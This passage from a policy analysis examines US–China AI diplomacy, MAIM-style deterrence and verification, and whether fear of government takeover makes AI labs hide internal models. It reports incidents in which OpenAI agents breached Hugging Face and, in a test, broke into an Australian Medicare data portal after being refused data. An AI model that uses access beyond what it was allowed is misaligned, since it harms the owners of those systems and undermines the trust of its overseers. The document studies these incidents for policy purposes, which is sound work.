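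Katzke and Futerman's argument is also conditional. They say that anyone who believes ASI would give a decisive advantage should fear a race, but they don't claim that this belief is true. A government that wants better AI for economic growth and ordinary military use has different incentives, and their argument doesn't show that it should hold back.

### How much can inspectors see?

States often say they would rather not pay for an arms race, yet they sign few treaties to prevent one. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this in their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which Katzke and Futerman discuss. An inspection that reveals enough to show a state is keeping its promise may also reveal enough to threaten that state's security. Inspectors who check that an army lacks one kind of weapon may learn which other weapons it has. If every useful inspection exposes too much, both states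 may prefer to keep arming.

Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests the problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and which a state uses throughout its economy and armed forces. The first feature means inspectors need more access, and the second means they will see more unrelated secrets. AI in general has both features. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about ASI, because they expect an ASI project to be separate from ordinary AI work and to need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

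Labs' internal use of their own AI weakens the case for optimism about inspections. Labs already use versions of their commercial models to build the next ones, so there may be no separate superintelligence project for an inspector to find. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre's chips are serving customers or running research experiments. To find out, an inspector might need records of the experiments, which are among the secrets a rival would most like to steal.

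A domestic agency could reduce this problem by examining the records itself and giving the foreign government only an agreed figure, such as the share of computing power that went to training new models. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can see internal data and publish an estimate while keeping the methods secret. But the Chinese government would have to trust the American agency that produced the figure, and it would have little reason to trust the NSA. A civilian agency would be somewhat more credible, especially if both countries had agreed on its methods and could question its staff.

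### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Some strategists think states could restrain one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. The sabotage could escalate from a cyberattack on the project to a military strike on a data centre. If every government expected this, none would have much to gain from such a bid.

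MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence, in which each side avoids attacking because the other would retaliate. But a government can usually tell that a nuclear attack has happened, whereas under MAIM it would have to act before its rival has finished developing a new technology. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal suggests. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before someone crossed it.

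An example with invented numbers shows how mistakes could accumulate. Suppose a state watches 200 large AI projects, of which 10 are real bids for dominance. Its spies correctly identify 90% of the real bids but also mistake 10% of the harmless projects for bids. The spies would flag 9 real bids and 19 harmless projects. If the state sabotaged them all, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects, and one real bid would escape.

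Better observation would not fix every problem with the proposal. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants much stricter limits on AI, argues that the proposal also leaves unclear what a state must do to trigger sabotage by its rivals. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a project. If it could not, the threat would not deter states.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the task is to make the standoff more stable. This is a fair reply to critics who hope the problem will go away, but it makes Arnold's objection more serious, because if states are likely to attack projects they fear, it matters even more that they can tell which ones are a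 threat.

An American government that learned early about its labs' unreleased systems could show a rival that no lab was making a bid for dominance. But the arrival of military staff at a lab might look like the start of such a bid. An agency that helped a lab keep out thieves could also make it harder for a rival to stop the project by cyberattack, the rival's least violent option. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage this way, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

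*Against racing to AGI* still credits deterrence with an advantage over racing. Deterrence would push both sides to slow down, at least for a while, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only its opponent. But the authors expect deterrence only to delay AI progress.

### What the Chinese state knows and wants

There is much less public evidence about what Chinese officials know of unreleased models in their own country. They have the legal power to find out, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. But officials who don't know a model exists may not think to ask about it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many services offered to the public, but exempt companies that develop such AI without offering it to the public in China. The rules therefore leave a gap for internal models, much like the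 American one.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before setting up such a channel, both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. This suggests that neither country has an adequate system yet. American officials who assume the Chinese government knows everything its companies do could therefore mistake a Chinese lab's accident for a government attack.

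Experts also disagree about whether the Chinese government is racing towards AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to practical use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI, supports his view. China's recent chip purchases may also support it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips that American licences allow it to buy, as it tried to build its own industry. A government that expected to win or lose an AGI race within two years would probably want every good chip it could get.

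Others, including the US-China Commission, think China is racing. In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023, its top leaders called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese phrase can also mean AI with many uses. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek openly pursue AGI, and the state could benefit from their work without having planned it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA.

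The armed forces may also want more from AI than economic planners do. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. This is a kind of military race, but an army can compete in it using existing models, without trying to be the first to build AGI.

The evidence fits a Chinese government that wants to lead in AI generally but does not treat reaching AGI first as its overriding priority. A visibly military American programme might change that, but a shortage of advanced chips would limit how quickly Chinese labs could speed up. Chinese leaders might therefore rely more on spying or diplomacy. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he also has an interest in defending export controls.

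People in China may not see American actions as defensive, even when Washington does. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. They expected tighter American controls and thought these would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Commentators may exaggerate their country's success, so their comments are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. But they show that an offer to share safety information may not reassure people who see it as a sign of weakness.

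### The talks of 2026

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

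At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 25 September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, though the Americans called the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese called it AI.

Telling security agencies early could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, whether or not it slows AI development. After the Hugging Face breach of 11 to 13 July, OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. If the victim in July had been a Chinese ministry, its staff would have had a week to wonder whether the United States had attacked them. American officials could not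 have explained the accident until the lab did.

Both governments would also have to agree on which incidents justify a warning. Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce many alerts and reveal more about each country's labs, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. With a high threshold, officials might not send a warning until the damage was severe. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

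Neither government would learn from the incident channel how close the other was to a breakthrough, so the channel could do little to correct exaggerated fears about capabilities. The dialogue might do more to correct them. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would let them describe a model's dangers in the same terms, even if neither revealed its best results.

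Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because a commander could be formally involved while approving whatever a machine recommends.

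The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition to lead in AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

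The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but its outcome is unconfirmed. Three days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the countries discuss a more ambitious subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system. American officials could not currently promise much on this, because labs can still decline to join their framework for testing models before release.

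## Would the prospect of government involvement make labs more secretive?

Critics of early disclosure to security agencies expect labs that foresee a government takeover to share less. If the critics are right, a policy meant to inform the government could leave it knowing less than before.

### Two kinds of secrecy

A lab can hide its progress from the state, or share it with the state while both hide it from the public and from rivals.

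Fear of intervention could produce the first kind of secrecy without anyone lying. A lab could keep a worrying test result among a few people, or send officials a policy specialist who has never seen it. Harris and Harris heard complaints in 2025 that some labs did something close to this. A lab could also delay the test, which would leave it with no result to report.

The second kind of secrecy comes from cooperation. Officials who learn of a valuable model usually want fewer people to know about it, and the lab doesn't want competitors or journalists to read what it told the government, so neither has much reason to end the confidentiality. The threshold in the June executive order is classified, for example, so a lab and the NSA may know that a model has crossed it while everyone else has to guess.

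A promise of confidentiality makes a lab more willing to talk to officials, but it also keeps more from the public. When labs hide work from officials, officials can't slow it. When labs tell officials but not the public, officials can still slow the work, but outsiders can't tell whether they are doing so, and foreign governments may assume the worst.

### A simple disclosure rule

Suppose a lab has an internal model that officials don't know about, and no law obliges it to tell them. If it cares only about its own interests, it will volunteer the information when

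B > Δp × L

where B is the benefit of telling, Δp is how much telling raises the chance of a takeover, and L is what the lab would lose in one.

As an invented example, a lab might gain $2 billion from telling security agencies early, through help with security and easier access to power and permits. A government takeover would cost its owners $100 billion, and the lab thinks telling would raise the chance of a takeover by 3 percentage points. The expected loss is $3 billion, which exceeds the benefit, so the lab stays silent. It would tell the agencies if it thought the increase was less than 2 points. Two labs with slightly different views of the government could therefore make opposite choices.

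A reporting duty makes silence costly. If the fine for concealment is $2 billion and the lab has a 25% chance of being caught, silence costs an expected $0.5 billion. That raises the advantage of telling to $2.5 billion, which is still too little. A 75% chance of being caught raises it to $3.5 billion, which is enough for the lab to tell. Actual fines are far smaller. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, too little to change the lab's decision in this example even if the state caught every offender. A legal duty can still discourage concealment, because many employees will refuse to help break a law.

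A promise of restraint would lower the lab's expected loss from telling. If Congress barred agencies from using safety reports to direct a lab's research, and this cut the added chance of takeover to 1 percentage point, the expected loss would fall to $1 billion and the lab would tell. Guaranteed compensation would also lower the expected loss, by reducing L. But the lab has to believe the promise, and the Pentagon's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic gave every lab a reason for doubt. A statute would be more convincing than a letter from an official, because a new president can drop what the last one offered.

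So far the example has assumed that silence doesn't make a takeover more likely. Suppose instead that the chance of a takeover is 5% if the lab tells officials about the model, 2% if it stays silent and nobody finds out, and 12% if officials discover the model themselves. With a 30% chance of discovery, silence also carries an overall risk of 5%. Telling then adds no risk, so the lab should do it for even a small benefit. A lab that speaks first can also explain the model and suggest safeguards before officials choose their own.

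| Situation (invented numbers) | Advantage of telling, before takeover risk | Expected loss from added takeover risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $2 billion | $3 billion | Silence |
| $2 billion fine, 25% chance of being caught | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | Silence |
| $2 billion fine, 75% chance of being caught | $3.5 billion | $3 billion | Tell |
| Credible promise of restraint | $2 billion | $1 billion | Tell |
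| No fine, but a 30% chance of discovery and a harsher response to it | $2 billion | $0 | Tell |

Officials can also draw conclusions from a lab's silence. If they know that every lab runs a certain test, the lab with the most reassuring result has a reason to report it. The lab with the next most reassuring result then has a reason to do the same, so that officials don't group it with the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It stops working when officials don't know whether a lab has run the test, and if labs must report results but don't have to test, they have a reason not to test.

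Labs can choose which facts to share, but the rule allows only for full disclosure or none. Reporting an attempted theft brings help from the state at little risk, whereas reporting that a model can break into military networks might make an agency want to control it. Fear is therefore more likely to make labs selective about what they share than completely silent. The rule also depends on labs seeing a takeover as a loss, and a lab facing ruinous lawsuits might not.

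### Cryptographers and the NSA

American researchers faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when universities began serious work on cryptography, a subject the NSA had dominated until then. In 1975 an NSA official told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American academic research, that only the NSA had legal authority to fund such work. The foundation could find no law granting the NSA that exclusive authority, but it agreed to let the agency review proposals.

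In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical system the next year. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, warning that publishing such work might break arms-export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own.

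The researchers consulted lawyers and mostly continued their work. The MIT team stopped mailing copies of its paper to the thousands of people who had asked for one, then resumed in December. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend.

In 1978 the government used a stronger power, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid an inventor to disclose something described in a patent application if publication might harm national security. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee received such an order for an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. They complained publicly, Davida's university protested, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

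These secrecy orders support the critics of early visibility, because the inventors had exposed themselves to control by informing the state. A cautious inventor could have concluded that it was better not to apply for a patent. But an inventor could also avoid an order by publishing first, because a secrecy order has little point once an idea is in print, and American law allowed a year after publication to file an application. Fear of the government could thus lead a researcher to publish work rather than keep it secret.

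Another dispute arose in 1980, when Adleman learned that the foundation would not fund part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. He refused the NSA's money, and the foundation eventually funded the work.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists that they might face much harsher legal controls if they rejected voluntary review.

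Many researchers cooperated, while others sent the NSA a copy only when they sent one to their colleagues, or sent nothing. The field kept growing, starting its main annual conference in 1981 and its international association in 1982. Some researchers probably cooperated to prevent something worse, which fits the idea that people disclose early to influence the response.

So the prospect of intervention did not push academic cryptography into secrecy, but this is only modest evidence about AI labs. Academics build careers by publishing, whereas a lab makes money partly by keeping its methods secret. The NSA mainly wanted researchers to publish less, so they could resist it by publishing. An AI lab that wanted to resist the Pentagon would gain nothing by giving its methods to competitors. The researchers also had less to lose, because the state could not take over a scattered academic field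 as it might take over a company. And anyone who quietly dropped a project or a patent out of fear would have left little trace.

### What executives said about nationalization

AI executives were thinking about a government takeover in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed it publicly around the end of February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Wilkins quotes him in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* as saying "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think this likely on the current path. He also called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important", according to a longer extract on SoylentNews.

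In the same online session, someone asked Katherine Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether its government contracts would force it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. She answered "No" and added that the company controlled which models it deployed. She was unusually direct in claiming that a lab could keep its most powerful model from the military, but she was describing contractual rights and did not say that OpenAI would hide the model's existence.

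Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the military. He argued in March that the public would support nationalization if technology companies eliminated office jobs and also refused to help the armed forces. xAI founder Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Karp said in June he had been telling technology leaders for six months that the government would nationalize their companies. He wanted companies to be "more disciplined", and his example of the problem was firms that boast about using AI to replace most of their staff.

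That advice was about what companies tell the public, and it came closer to recommending secrecy than any of the other remarks. But an executive who planned to hide a model from the government probably wouldn't say so in an interview, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence that no one plans to.

By September, Karp had a different explanation of how nationalization might come about. If a product can cause unlimited harm, its maker faces unlimited liability, and he suggested that labs might respond by telling the government, "Nationalise us, please" (NDTV, *Nationalise Us, Please*). He was guessing at other companies' motives, and Palantir might benefit if labs became more willing to supply the military. Still, a lab in that position would have a reason to tell officials about its product's dangers, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

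Lichtenberg writes that Altman had also privately suggested a government ownership stake to officials, well before Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one in June. Sanders wanted a one-time tax that would take 50% of the largest AI companies' stock and give the public voting rights and board seats. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a 5% government stake in each leading company, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. President Trump said in October that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

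Offering a small stake could help a company avoid losing a large one. For a company worth $1 trillion, 5% is $50 billion and 50% is $500 billion. The offer would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of Sanders' tax by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Altman reasoned this way, and he may simply think the public should share the profits. Either way, a company that feared any state involvement would be unlikely to invite the government to become a shareholder.

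### Labs that asked for more oversight

The labs' requests are the best public evidence against the claim that government involvement would make them more secretive. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release. It also proposed regular assessments by outside organisations certified by CAISI. These would cover powerful internal deployments, how the lab monitors them, the security of its models and progress towards AI that improves AI. They would therefore include work that pre-release tests could miss.

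The blueprint also protects the company. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for its test, the developer could release the model anyway. The duty to report critical safety incidents covers "deployed models", which might leave out accidents during training or internal testing, where OpenAI's agents caused their most embarrassing incidents of 2026.

OpenAI repeated the request after those incidents became public. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) that the company had called for mandatory federal rules. NDTV Profit reported in *No IPO For OpenAI* that later that month OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards, including ones for incident reports.

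In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators embedded in the company, a step that needed no law. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a lab can notice things its managers would rather not report, which raises the chance that a lab would be caught breaking the disclosure rule.

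But these evaluators would not be government officials. A lab could give access to a nonprofit such as METR because it trusts METR more than the NSA, and still withhold some results from both. It could also limit what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October study.

Asking for a rule also differs from volunteering information, because a common rule requires competitors to disclose too, so no lab is put at a disadvantage by being candid alone. A rule can also limit the state, as OpenAI's blueprint does by denying CAISI the power to block a release. A lab that was very afraid of a government takeover might therefore campaign for regulation. Labs' requests for regulation count against the prediction that this fear makes them avoid the government, but they don't show that labs lack the fear.

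### Why did Australia hear so late?

The best-documented delay of 2026 involved OpenAI and the Australian government. In a test, an internal OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicines. When it couldn't get the data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

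The breach happened in the early morning of 19 June, according to emails and messages released to the Australian parliament in November and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had first said it happened on 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Three delays followed the breach.

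| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 19 September | The news travelled from an agency inbox to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Only the second delay could have been deliberate concealment from the government. The first was a failure of monitoring, since OpenAI found the breach while searching through billions of past agent runs. The third happened inside the government. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. They then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw.

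OpenAI has explained the 29 days in two ways. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical people instead of ministers (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The two accounts are compatible, because the first explains the timing and the second explains whom staff contacted. But both come from the company, and neither rules out another motive.

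There are some grounds for suspicion. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman in early September, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach by then, though Altman himself may not have. The company also had legal reasons to be careful. Once the breach was public, the government set up a task force to consider whether it was a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

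Other facts suggest that slow procedure caused the delay. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so OpenAI could probably have hidden it by saying nothing. The email offered a briefing and described how the agent got in. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. After it began monitoring training runs in real time and decided to notify people before it had all the facts, it reported a later hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. But by then the scandal had made silence much riskier for the company, so fear of being found out could also explain the faster notice.

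The documents contain clearer evidence of the second kind of secrecy. On 18 September, a security official at the agency that runs Medicare wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Government staff worried that the company would announce it before they were ready. Albanese told the public six days later, so any joint silence was short. But the government still hasn't released the findings of its own review, only the recommendations.

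### How Australia changed the choice

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It plans a safety regulator that can impose significant penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The recommendation itself was only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting within a time limit (Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026)). Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

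The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. This could discourage labs from complying with the reporting duty, because a prompt report might give prosecutors evidence against them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that once others learn of an incident, the lab has a 10% chance of having to pay a $50 million penalty under the new offence. Reporting the incident then costs the lab an expected $5 million. If the lab stays silent and has a 20% chance of being caught, its expected cost is only $1 million. Adding a $20 million fine for concealment raises that to $5 million, the same as reporting. Any protection for prompt reports would then make reporting cheaper than silence. So the protection matters at least as much as the fine, especially when discovery is unlikely.

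OpenAI and Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that they would welcome compulsory reporting. Kwon said it would set clear expectations, which OpenAI had struggled to work out for itself. With a deadline, a lab acting in good faith would not have to decide for itself how much it must know before reporting.

### Telling fear of takeover from ordinary caution

A lab may withhold information because it fears a government takeover, wants to protect its business, or is following its lawyers' advice. These motives should produce different patterns of withholding.

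| Motive | What the lab would hide most | From whom | What would make it more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of takeover | Capabilities that an agency might want | Security agencies in its own country | Binding limits on how agencies use reports |
| Commercial caution | Methods, plans and embarrassing faults | Rivals, customers and investors | Confidential treatment |
| Legal caution | Facts that could prove fault | Regulators, prosecutors and people who might sue | Protection for prompt reports |

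Fear of takeover is a poor explanation for the Medicare delay. OpenAI was slow to report an accident, not a new capability, to a foreign government that had no realistic way to seize an American company. The fear could still have played a part, because news given to Canberra might soon have reached Washington, where OpenAI was already under pressure over the Hugging Face breach. The company's internal messages between 12 August and 10 September could show whether anyone raised this concern.

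Comparing how long the other victims waited to be told would also help. If OpenAI told private companies within days of finding a breach but made governments wait weeks, it was probably worried about governments in particular. If everyone waited about a month, slow investigation would be the better explanation.

American labs' dealings with their own government would provide a more direct test. In 2026, the Pentagon's ultimatum in February and the order that shut down Fable 5 in June gave Anthropic strong reasons to fear state control. If fear of takeover makes labs secretive, Anthropic's private reports to CAISI should have come later or contained less after each event, particularly about hacking and other abilities with military uses. After June, the company publicly promised earlier access and faster warnings, but only the officials who received the reports know whether it kept that promise.
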